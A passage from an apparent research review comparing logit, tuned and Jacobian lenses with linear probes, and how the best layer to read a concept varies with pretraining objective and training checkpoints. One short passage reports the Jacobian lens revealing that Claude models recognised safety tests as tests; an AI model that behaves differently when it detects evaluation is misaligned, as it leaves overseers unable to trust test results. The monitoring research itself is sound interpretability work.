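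This objection applies less to their results on facts. When the answer was three tokens long, as in "New York City", the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked prediction around layer 27 of 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The relative depth of the same fact therefore ranges from 0.84 for the first token to 0.38 for the third.

The best evidence for the tuned lens comes from an experiment that used a different method. Gupta and colleagues took an activation from a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch happened where the tuned lens predicted, at the depth where the valid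 answers filled the top ranks.

The prediction failed in Llama3-8B. The word "neutral", which was not one of the options, ranked near the top in the middle layers, and lower-case letters sometimes appeared instead of capitals. Because the rule counted only the exact options, it put the switch at too late a layer. The tuned lens is therefore a decent guide to the middle layers if one doesn't require exact words.

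### How late is the logit lens?

*Verbalizable Representations* mainly presents a third method, the Jacobian lens, which gives a rough idea of how much the logit lens misses. Instead of fitting the output, it measures how a small change to the stream at layer l would affect the final stream, at the current token and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

pₗ = softmax(W_U · Norm(Jₗhₗ))

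If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that the activation makes the model more likely to output in general, not only in the current text.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently computing 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word it was copying. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

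In one model, on prompts with a known intermediate step of this kind, the Jacobian lens began to recover the step about 38% of the way through the network, while the logit lens began at about 62%. The gap was large on multilingual prompts, which is a reason to doubt that concepts in Llama-2 really first appear halfway through the model. The tuned lens did worst of the three and recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt, even though it was the best at predicting the model's next word at every depth.

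The Jacobian lens's word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model and show only the upcoming output in the last few layers. Each entry is a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "ext". A handful of word vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so the word lists miss much of what the activations contain. The method is also new, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it on a much older and smaller model.

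### When a probe and a lens disagree

Language models are bad at counting letters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models of 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

Yet linear probes at the last token of the word predicted the right count for words not in the training set, with over 80% accuracy at most layers. This held whether or not the model answered correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was below 80% at every layer.

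The logit lens does not show this. Datta and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one on prompts that the models got wrong, and the gap emerged in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer alone raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%. They describe this as late layers suppressing a correct answer that the model had already computed.

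The lens results are limited evidence. They cover only wrong answers, so the gap had to end up positive. The gap also starts near zero whenever neither answer has much probability in the early layers, which is normal for a logit lens. A late rise could therefore mean that the last layers suppress the right answer, or only that the model produces its wrong answer there. A test on Qwen2.5-3B gives better evidence of suppression. Datta and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another, and found that copying in the output of one attention head in the last layer made the correct answer less likely, even though that output came from a prompt the model had answered correctly.

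Whatever the mechanism, someone who relied on the logit lens would have thought that these models did not represent the count, even though a probe would have found it in the early layers.

### The unembedding changes during training

Comparing checkpoints adds a further difficulty. The unembedding is a trained part of the model, so a logit lens at step 1,000 and one at step 100,000 are different instruments. Write w for a word's row in the unembedding and h for the stream that it multiplies. Between two checkpoints, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in the word's score into

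Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the stream, the second from the unembedding, and the third from both changing together. The score alone isn't enough to tell which term is responsible.

A made-up example shows how that can look like a change in depth. A four-layer model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Here, w is the row for "are" minus the row for "is", so a positive score means "are" is ahead. Between the two checkpoints, w changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and the activations stay the same. The table leaves out normalisation to keep the sums short.

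| Layer | Stream at both checkpoints | Score at early checkpoint | Score at late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | 3 | 5 |

The lens first gives "are" the higher score at layer 3 in the early checkpoint and at layer 2 in the late one. Only the unembedding changed between the two checkpoints, so a probe would detect the plural at layer 2 in both. The lens results alone would wrongly suggest that further training moved the concept from a relative depth of 0.75 to 0.50.

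He and colleagues looked only at the stream after the last layer, so they did not measure a false shift in depth like this one, but they did show that its cause is real. They tracked every row of the unembedding across 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and found that it reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training). Around the same time, the rows in Pythia-160M came to group words into categories such as animals. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe, the largest changes came at 1 to 3% of the main training stage, but they didn't stand out clearly from chance (p = 0.12).

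The activations encoded grammatical number before the unembedding could decode it. By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's own unembedding was still at chance when choosing between "is" and "are", and so was the best unembedding taken from any other intermediate checkpoint.

Using the final unembedding for every checkpoint is an unreliable fix for the problem. On Pythia-1B at step 1,000, it raised accuracy on the same kind of sentence from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on how the whole set of word vectors had turned during training, which makes it weak evidence about what the early activations contained. Results from a borrowed unembedding can also change for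 a purely technical reason. Doubling one number in a model's final normalisation and halving the matching column of its unembedding leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it changes the results when another checkpoint's unembedding is used.

To test whether the unembedding's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of that matrix. With a higher rate, the unembedding developed earlier and the outputs caught up with the probes sooner, while the final losses were almost the same. They trained each model only once, but the result means that two training recipes can produce different lens curves early in training for a reason that has little to do with the models' final quality.

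The lag occurs mostly early in training. After the reorganisation, the unembedding that works best on a checkpoint is its own or a neighbour's, so comparing two late checkpoints is safer, though a middle layer could still drift relative to the unembedding after the last layer has settled. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens also have this problem because both pass through the unembedding, and the tuned lens takes its training target from it as well. Comparisons between a small model and a large one are affected too, because each model has its own unembedding.

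### Choosing between a lens and a probe

A lens is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. In safety tests of Claude models, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test as a test. Finding this required no labelled examples. If only the logit lens is available, it is worth using from the middle of the model upwards. A missing word is weak evidence that the concept is missing, especially if the concept has no single-token name.

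The logit and tuned lenses can also show at which layer a model's answer becomes fixed. The tuned lens does this better because it is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, but that training makes it a poor choice for detecting when the output conceals what the model has computed.

A probe is a better tool than the lens for building a monitor, or for supporting a claim that a concept sits deeper in one model than in another. Barez and colleagues list comparing layers among the appropriate uses of probes, and warn that a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent. Anyone comparing checkpoints should train new probes at each one, including step 0, to see how much a probe can read from an untrained network. Plotting the lens curve as well takes little extra work. If the word moves to an earlier layer but the probe's plateau stays where it was, the model has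 probably changed how it puts the concept into words.

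## What the pretraining objective changes

A language model is pretrained to predict the next word, so its last layers turn activations into scores for possible next words. Other networks learn by filling in missing words, matching pictures to captions or sorting pictures into categories, so their last layers produce different outputs. A concept that contributes little to the final output may be easier to read in an earlier layer.

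A probe can do worse at the last layers than at earlier ones, even though layers only add to the residual stream. Sometimes a late layer cancels the concept. Late layers can also write so much else that the concept becomes relatively small. Suppose one slot in the stream holds 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the last layers add an output component of size 20 in other slots. If the final normalisation scales the vector to length 1, the harm value shrinks to about 0.05. A probe can still read it, but it needs a weight 20 times as large, which makes the penalty λ‖w‖² on that weight 400 times as large. With few training examples, the probe will probably do worse than it would a few layers earlier.

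Researchers disagree about which objectives have this effect, and whether the objective is even the main cause.

### Thirty-two text tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's activations as summaries of texts on 32 public tasks, such as sorting news posts by topic, finding duplicate questions and rating how similar two sentences are. Only one task, detecting toxic comments, is close to a safety concept. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, an older model that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap.

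In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the layer after seeing the scores could explain part of a 2% gain but could hardly explain a 16% gain.

To explain the pattern, they measured how spread out the tokens of a prompt are at each layer. Let the rows of a matrix Z be the activation vectors of the prompt's tokens. The matrix K = ZZᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its non-zero eigenvalues e₁, …, eᵣ give the tokens' total squared length along each of r perpendicular directions, and pᵢ = eᵢ / (e₁ + … + eᵣ) is the share of direction i. The prompt entropy is

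S_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

They mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, which is the familiar

S₁ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a prompt has four tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length, each share is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If all four vectors are identical, there is only one direction and the entropy is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. (Intrinsic dimension is a different measure, which describes how a layer's activations vary between texts.)

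Prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M but stays high throughout BERT. Skean and colleagues argue that a next-word predictor has to filter out detail in its middle layers, while BERT has access to the whole text at once and can keep more of it. They describe Mamba's curve as flatter than Pythia's, although in one figure caption they describe both models as showing pronounced changes.

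The dip is weaker evidence of filtering than it looks, because longer vectors contribute more to K. If one of the four perpendicular tokens were 100 times as long as the others, the entropy would fall from 1.39 to about 0.003, although a probe could still tell all four apart. Skean and colleagues found that the dip appears mainly after a layer's output is added to the residual stream, and only mildly in the output itself. Filtering could explain this, but so could a few vectors growing very long as the layers add to them.

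They report that lower entropy correlates strongly with better task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. But that model has only 24 layers, and both quantities change smoothly with depth. Two smooth curves that both bend in the middle will correlate even if they are unrelated.

### The case for next-token prediction

Skean and colleagues then tested image models, whose pretraining objectives vary more. They trained probes on every layer of five models to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

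| Model | What it learns to do | Probe accuracy with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predict a human label | Rises to the last layer |
| BEiT | Fill in hidden patches of an image | Rises to the last layer |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches of an image | Rises to the last layer |
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for altered versions of an image | Rises to the last layer |
| AIM | Predict the next patch, in a fixed order | Peaks at intermediate layers |

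AIM also showed the dip in entropy. It has the same training objective as language models but uses the same type of data as the other four models, so the researchers concluded that the main cause of the dip is autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the ones before it.

The conclusion is based on a single autoregressive image model, and the paper's text results don't fit it well. Mamba predicts the next token just as Pythia does, so if its entropy curve really is flatter, the objective can't be the whole explanation. The paper also reports that intermediate layers beat the last one in every architecture tested, including BERT, which is not autoregressive. So next-token training explains at most the dip in entropy, not why BERT's last layer is a poor choice.

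Their comparison of three versions of Llama 3 8B is closer to a controlled test. Two of the versions were trained further so that every token could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Prompt entropy was higher than the original's in one of them and lower in the other, which was also trained on labelled examples. Removing the left-to-right restriction therefore doesn't reliably remove the compression.

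### An image model with its best features in the middle

A clearer counterexample came from researchers at Meta. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a 50-layer image model on 5.4 billion pictures with captions, then on 22 million videos. The objective is contrastive, which means that the model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. If vᵢ is the vector for picture i in a batch and tᵢ the vector for its caption, the usual loss for that picture is

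−log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ / τ) )

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when the picture's vector is closer to its own caption than to the others. Nothing here runs from left to right. Because the loss depends on only one vector per picture, the last layer doesn't need to keep track of where each object is.

They tested the layers of several image models on three tasks that depend on position. Each cell below gives the best layer's score, that layer's relative depth in brackets, and the last layer's score.

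| Model and objective | Tracking an object (higher is better) | Labelling every region (higher is better) | Estimating distance (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, matching captions | 56.8 (0.64), last 42.8 | 41.5 (0.88), last 38.6 | 0.249 (0.78), last 0.309 |
| CLIP-L, matching captions | 39.4 (0.71), last 37.1 | 39.4 (0.79), last 38.3 | 0.366 (0.79), last 0.397 |
| AIMv2-3B, writing captions | 54.7 (0.54), last 29.3 | 41.6 (0.83), last 31.9 | 0.311 (0.67), last 0.326 |
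| DINOv2-g, matching altered images | 58.5 (1.00), last 58.5 | 48.7 (0.93), last 48.4 | 0.279 (0.68), last 0.290 |

The best layer of Perception Encoder depends on the task, ranging from layer 32 for tracking to layer 44 for labelling regions. DINOv2's performance barely drops in the last layers on these tasks, but on questions about a picture it peaks in the middle layers and then drops. Bolya and colleagues observe that performance declines less in the late layers when the task is closer to the pretraining method.

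Another of their experiments shows this within a single model. They connected a language model to layer 41, 47 or 50 (the last) of Perception Encoder and trained the combination. On questions that require reading text in documents and charts, the three versions scored 65.5, 65.9 and 56.6, so the last layer was by far the worst. On writing captions, they scored 112.8, 115.7 and 116.7. The last layer did best on this task because Perception Encoder's pretraining objective was based on captions.

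They also found a mechanism for the peak in tracking. Up to layer 32, each patch of the picture draws mostly on nearby patches. From layer 33, a few background patches collect information about the whole image, and every other patch draws on them. The tracking test compares patches directly, with no trained component that could use this global information, so it works best just before the change.

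The strongest evidence that training causes the late decline is that further training removed it. Bolya and colleagues cut off the last three layers, attached a language model to layer 47, and trained on 70 million examples of generating text from pictures and videos. Afterwards, the last remaining layer was the best in every category of language task, including locating an object from a description, which the new training data contained no examples of. The experiment changed both the data and the objective, so it can't separate their effects, but it shows that a weak last layer isn't built into the architecture.

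Two models with nominally the same objective can have different best layers if they implement it differently. In one experiment, changing how the model combines its patches into the single vector vᵢ, with the amount of training held fixed, moved the best layer for detecting objects deeper.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the rising curves in vision. The pretraining data for the image models in Skean and colleagues' comparison included ImageNet. The last layer may work well on images similar to the pretraining data and badly on other images, whatever the objective.

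One study probed a ViT with 86 million parameters, trained to predict human labels on a large version of ImageNet, on 11 other image datasets. On photographs of flowers, the last layers did well. On small images with speckle noise, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. When the model was first fine-tuned on each dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. A ViT was also among the models whose accuracy rose to the last layer on ImageNet, so in the same kind of model, accuracy can either keep rising to the last layer or peak earlier.

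The fine-tuning result doesn't establish the cause, because fine-tuning makes the images familiar but also trains the last layer to output the labels that the probe is tested on. The study also had no independent measure of how unfamiliar each set was, and instead ordered the sets by how well the fine-tuned models did.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in a larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained probes on clean images and tested them on the same kinds of image with increasing amounts of blur, noise or snow. Across 15 vision models, the best place to probe moved earlier in the network as the corruption got heavier. The model, its objective and the labels stayed the same, so the unfamiliar images must have caused the shift.

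Their other main result is less convincing. Across 18 image sets, they found a rank correlation of 0.87 between a set's difficulty and the accuracy gained by probing at the best location instead of the last layer. But they define difficulty as the probe's error at the last layer, which also limits the possible gain, so a probe that is already 99.6% accurate there can gain at most 0.4 points.

In the follow-up, choosing the best location cut the error by 15.7% in ViT, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3. AIMv2, the autoregressive family, gained less than ViT and DINOv2, which suggests that autoregression isn't the main cause. The researchers chose among eight points inside each layer as well as among layers, so the figures don't measure the effect of depth alone. They also note that the families differ in architecture and data, and that families that had processed more data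 gained less.

AIMv2 differs somewhat from AIM because it was trained together with a separate decoder that generates the output. The decoder can do some of the conversion that the image model's last layers would otherwise have to do. This may be why AIMv2's last layer still works well for recognising objects, even though it does very badly at tracking them.

### Speech and other sound

Audio models provide further evidence that autoregression is not the only reason the last layer can do worse than an earlier one. *Listening at the Right Layer* compares models with many objectives, including transcribing speech, matching sounds to text and filling in masked audio. In about half of the combinations of model and task, the last layer scored at least 10 points lower than an earlier one, and the largest gaps were 24 to 38 points. *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* reports the same largest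 gaps for seven models, none of which learns by predicting the next piece of audio from the previous ones. Its tasks range from recognising everyday sounds to recognising emotion in speech.

Models that do learn this way also peak in the middle, as Skean and colleagues would expect. *Listening Forward* (2026) describes three sizes of such a model. In all three, the best layer was roughly halfway through, and scores fell by about 3 to 5 points by the last layer. *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval* (2021) reports that in Jukebox, a 72-layer music generator, average performance on tasks such as naming the genre or key peaked in the middle layers.

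The results conflict for Whisper, which learned to transcribe speech and is one of the seven models above. *VocSim* (2025) reports that the choice among Whisper's 32 layers typically changed precision by less than 1% when matching sounds with the same content. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) tested each layer of a model derived from Whisper through further pretraining, and accuracy on everyday sounds rose steadily to 92.4% at the last layer. As with Perception Encoder, the additional training probably moved the useful features to the end. Whisper also has a separate decoder that writes the transcript, and *Zero-Shot End-To-End Spoken Question Answering In Medical Domain* (2024) suggests that this is one reason its last layers carry so much of the information about the words.

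The pretraining objective doesn't determine the best layer, even for a single task. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) tested WavLM Base, a 12-layer speech model, on detecting faked voices. Layer 4 gave the lowest error on unfamiliar recordings. One earlier study of the same model also found that layer 4 was best, but another found that layer 11 was. The studies used different training recordings and classifiers, and nobody knows which difference matters.

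In most of the seven audio models, a good way to choose a layer without labels was to pick the one whose activations were spread most evenly over many directions. This layer gave fewer errors than the last layer on 11 of 12 speech recognition tests in languages with little data. But the rule failed for some masked speech models, where useful differences lay along a few directions. In Pythia, by contrast, low entropy went with better scores. The two measures are not identical, but they are similar enough that one shouldn't assume a peak or a dip marks the best layer in a new model.

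### Proteins

Protein models are useful for comparing pretraining objectives because all three major ones are in common use. These models process a protein as a string of amino acids, much as a language model processes a string of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 protein models from seven families. Some are trained to fill in masked amino acids, some to predict the next one, and some to recover a sequence from a corrupted version (diffusion).

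One study of seven families of protein models used each model's own output head at every layer to predict which mutations would damage a protein, and compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In six of the families, performance generally improved with depth. In the larger models it then levelled off, and the last layer wasn't generally worse than the middle. In the larger ProGen2 models, which predict the next amino acid, performance changed little after the first half of the layers. The seventh family, ESM3, is a masked model that also takes in the protein's three-dimensional structure. Its performance was nearly flat for the first 60% of the layers and improved mostly after that.

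This need not contradict the results for text, even though the next-token models here show no peak in the middle, because the test favours the last layer in two ways. First, the output head fits the last layer best, as with the logit lens, so it may miss information that a probe could read from earlier layers. Second, judging whether a mutation is harmful is close to judging how likely an amino acid is, which the models learned to do. The last layer should therefore do well on this test with any pretraining objective.

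A second experiment didn't have this problem. Siji and colleagues skipped one layer at some positions in the sequence and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. In every family that doesn't predict the next token, they found two stretches of layers where skipping a layer had little effect, one early and one late. They don't report the early stretch for the autoregressive families. The objective may affect how both the early and late layers work, though the families also differ in their data, and Siji and colleagues don't treat comparisons between families as part of their study.

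### When to avoid the last layer

None of these studies changes only the objective, so none can show that autoregression by itself weakens the last layer. Autoregression isn't necessary for this weakness, because caption-matching models and masked speech models have it too, sometimes to a greater degree. The explanation that fits most of the results is that the last layer works well when a task needs the same information as the pretraining objective and the inputs resemble the pretraining data, and works less well as the task or the inputs differ more from those in pretraining.

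In a model that matches pictures to captions, the last layer is a reasonable place to look for a picture's overall content but a poor one for positions or text within it. A supervised image classifier's last layer is a safe choice only for images like those in its training data. Masked speech models need a sweep across layers every time, because the best layer varies so much and the losses from choosing the wrong one are large.

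For language models, using the last layer may hurt performance less than the 16% figure suggests. Odonnat and colleagues also probed nine newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 text classification tasks. The best depth was between 50 and 70% in all of them. But moving the probe from the residual stream at the last layer to the one at 60% depth raised accuracy by only half a point on average, and lowered it by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama. The loss from using the last layer could still be large for a particular concept, and these were general text tasks, not tests for deception or false statements.

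Skean (2025), in *Layer by Layer Uncovering Hidden Representations in Language Models*, a talk about the earlier paper, advised testing layers from 20 to 70% of depth. That range is a sensible start for a language model, but a sweep that stopped at 70% would have missed Perception Encoder's best layer for two of the three position tasks. Including the last layer takes almost no extra work and shows whether it is worse.

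Odonnat and colleagues gained the most by choosing both the depth and the point within the layer to probe. In eight of the nine models, choosing the best depth alone gained at least as much as choosing the best point within the last layer. At 60% of depth, probing the normalised vector that enters the MLP gained 2.4 points on average over the last layer's residual stream, compared with half a point for the raw residual stream at the same depth. The team averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so normalising may have helped by stopping a few very long vectors from dominating the average. If so, a probe on a single token would gain less.

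## What more training data changes

Repeating the layer sweep at each checkpoint of a single model isolates the effect of more training tokens. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia and OLMo-2, another open model family with public checkpoints. In Pythia and in the OLMo-2 run described below, each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens. Pythia's training ends at step 143,000.

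This work suggests that the best layer for predicting brain activity moves earlier as training goes on, and that moral concepts settle in the middle layers and stay there. Both conclusions may be true, since they concern different things and the shift to earlier layers may be small.

### A peak that starts earlier in better models

The argument for an earlier shift is based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe a layer's activations locally. A crumpled sheet of paper in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two numbers specify any position on the sheet.

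One can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. Run many texts through the model, take one activation vector per text, and measure the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and to its second nearest (r₂). If the points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood of a d-dimensional surface, the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁ follows

P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

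so log μ has an average of 1/d, and the estimate from N points is

d = N / Σ log μᵢ

An average log μ of 0.5 means the second neighbour is typically about 65% further away than the first, which gives d = 2. An average of 0.05 means it is about 5% further away, which gives d = 20.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used a version of this estimator that is less sensitive to noise because it is based on more distant neighbours. They applied it to five language models, each with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. The activation vectors had 4,096 numbers, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the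 team shuffled the words of the texts, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer.

Abstract features became readable at about the same depth as the peak. Probes for sentence length, a superficial property, became less accurate there, while probes that detected swapped words or a word that didn't fit the sentence reached or nearly reached their best accuracy. Classifiers for toxic comments also stopped improving within the peak and stayed level afterwards. The start of the peak is therefore a rough guide to where such concepts are first readable, but little help in choosing the best later layer.

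The peak tended to start earlier in models that were better at predicting the next token. Cheng and colleagues compared the start of the peak with the model's surprisal, which is its average error in predicting the next token, across 15 combinations of model and text collection, and found a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01).

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 15 points come from only five models. OPT supplies three of the points. If those three had the latest peaks and the highest surprisals, and the other twelve showed no relationship, the expected correlation would still be about 0.48. The five models also differ in architecture and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tokens. Cheng and colleagues did look at checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, but the changes they report are that the intrinsic dimension grew at every layer and the peak became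 sharper.

### The best layer for predicting brain activity

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) provides more direct evidence of a shift. Three people listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a brain scanner. Cheng and Antonello gave the same words to nine checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. For each checkpoint, they trained a linear map from each layer's activations to the activity at each point in the brain.

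Across all layers and checkpoints, a layer's intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with how well it predicted brain activity. The peak in intrinsic dimension moved during training and settled at layer 13 of 32, a relative depth of 0.41, which also became the best layer for predicting brain activity. The researchers conclude that as models get larger and more thoroughly trained, this layer "slowly drifts to earlier in the model", and that the model builds its abstract features in fewer layers.

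The conclusion combines the effects of model size and training, but it comes from only two model families, Pythia and OPT. Only Pythia had checkpoints, so the evidence about training comes from a single run. The study also tracked the highest-scoring layer, which can shift by several layers for no meaningful reason when scores are similar across layers.

It is also uncertain how much we can learn about a concept like deception from a brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of this kind. In one, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for the length of the activation vectors. In another, models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, which suggests that further training would change brain scores little.

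Part of the drift may happen at the very start of training. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension at each layer of three Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all three, it fell sharply before about step 1,000 and then took on a different pattern across the layers. Scores on language benchmarks began to rise at about the same time. Step 1,000 is only 0.7% of the way through training, during the period when Pythia's unembedding also reorganises. Cheng and Antonello's first checkpoint is also from step 1,000, so their earliest curves describe a model that had only just begun to acquire the abilities those benchmarks measure, and few people will build a monitor for a model at that stage.

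### Moral meaning over 37 checkpoints

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the best evidence on depth for a concept closer to safety. It examines checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens).

In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In a second set, the words were mild and the moral difference came from the context. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her younger brother in one sentence and to "humiliate" him in the other. Two further sets tested sentiment and grammar. The table gives the first training step at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%. The word baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only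 which words occur.

| What the probe had to detect | Word baseline | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning from context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The order in the table is exactly that of the word baselines, so it could simply reflect how well the words alone predict the labels. The table therefore doesn't establish that the model learns moral vocabulary first, moral meaning next and grammar last. The step-5,000 figure is an average over four random splits of the data, which individually gave steps between 4,000 and 7,000.

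Reblitz-Richardson therefore ran a harder test. It used four types of context sentence, in which the moral meaning depended on the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. The probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words with the others. On the finished model, the probe scored 84.8% and the word classifier 59.8%, which is good evidence that the probe was detecting more than vocabulary. During the model's training, the probe's score rose from 55% at the start to 78% by step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, then barely changed up to step 36,000.

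Once moral meaning from context was readable, the best layer settled between layers 8 and 10, a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.6, and stayed there for the rest of the 36,000 steps. The finished model was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, roughly 29 times as many as at the end of those steps. Its best layer was layer 7, one to three layers closer to the input, with 85.8% accuracy. With 400 sentences in the dataset, the standard error at that accuracy is nearly two points, which could easily change which of the neighbouring layers scores best. The result fits a slow drift to earlier layers about as well as it fits no drift.

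Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, also found that safety-related concepts become readable early. They trained linear probes for five dimensions of trustworthiness on 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the middle layers already separated the concepts linearly after the early part of pretraining. Skean and colleagues likewise found that the intermediate layers changed most across Pythia's checkpoints. Wu and Wei tracked the error of a truth probe across checkpoints of OLMo-3 but don't report which layers they chose, so their results can't show whether truth became readable at a different depth.

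### Measuring how much noise a probe tolerates

Probe accuracy is of limited use for tracking a concept through training because it soon nears its ceiling. On the morally loaded words, average accuracy in OLMo-2 1B reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat. The representation could keep changing after that without affecting accuracy.

Reblitz-Richardson's solution was to add random noise to the activations and find out how much it takes to break the probe. For the probe fₗ at layer l, the critical noise is

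σ*ₗ = the smallest σ for which accuracy of fₗ on (hₗ + ε) < 0.6, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where N(0, σ²I) means independent noise of standard deviation σ in every dimension. The test tries a fixed list of values from 0.1 to 100. A high σ* can mean that the two classes lie far apart, or that many directions carry the same information.

At first, depth seemed to have a large effect on noise tolerance. At step 36,000, the late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as the early ones. Average tolerance also fell after accuracy had levelled off, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000.

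Most of this turned out to come from activation size. Suppose an early layer marks immoral sentences with +0.1 and harmless ones with −0.1, while a late layer uses +0.8 and −0.8. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 ruins the first signal but has little effect on the second. But if everything else in the late layer is also eight times as large, the two layers represent the concept equally well. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation grew about eightfold between the early and late layers.

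The correction is to divide each layer's activations by their root mean square, retrain the probe and then add the noise. After this, the late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as the early ones, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat even that difference as real, because the shape of the activations also varies between layers. The average rose only slightly over time, from 13.8 to 15.0. So the corrected measure provides no evidence that moral vocabulary kept moving deeper, or kept getting more robust, after step 4,000. Any comparison of layers that adds noise or a steering vector of fixed length needs a similar correction.

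### What changes at a fixed depth

More training can make late layers worse for some probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and Pythia-6.9B to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Inflection was easy to read at all depths from the earliest checkpoints on. Accuracy on the dictionary form was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards, and was lower in deeper layers.

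At the same time, selectivity for the dictionary form rose gradually, mainly in the middle and late layers. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random word labels. The two results together suggest that the late layers carried less of the word's exact identity, which a probe needs to memorise labels. A safety probe that relies partly on vocabulary could then score lower in the late layers and stay about the same in the early ones. Its best layer would shift towards the input, making the concept appear to move earlier even if the model still represented it in the same layers.

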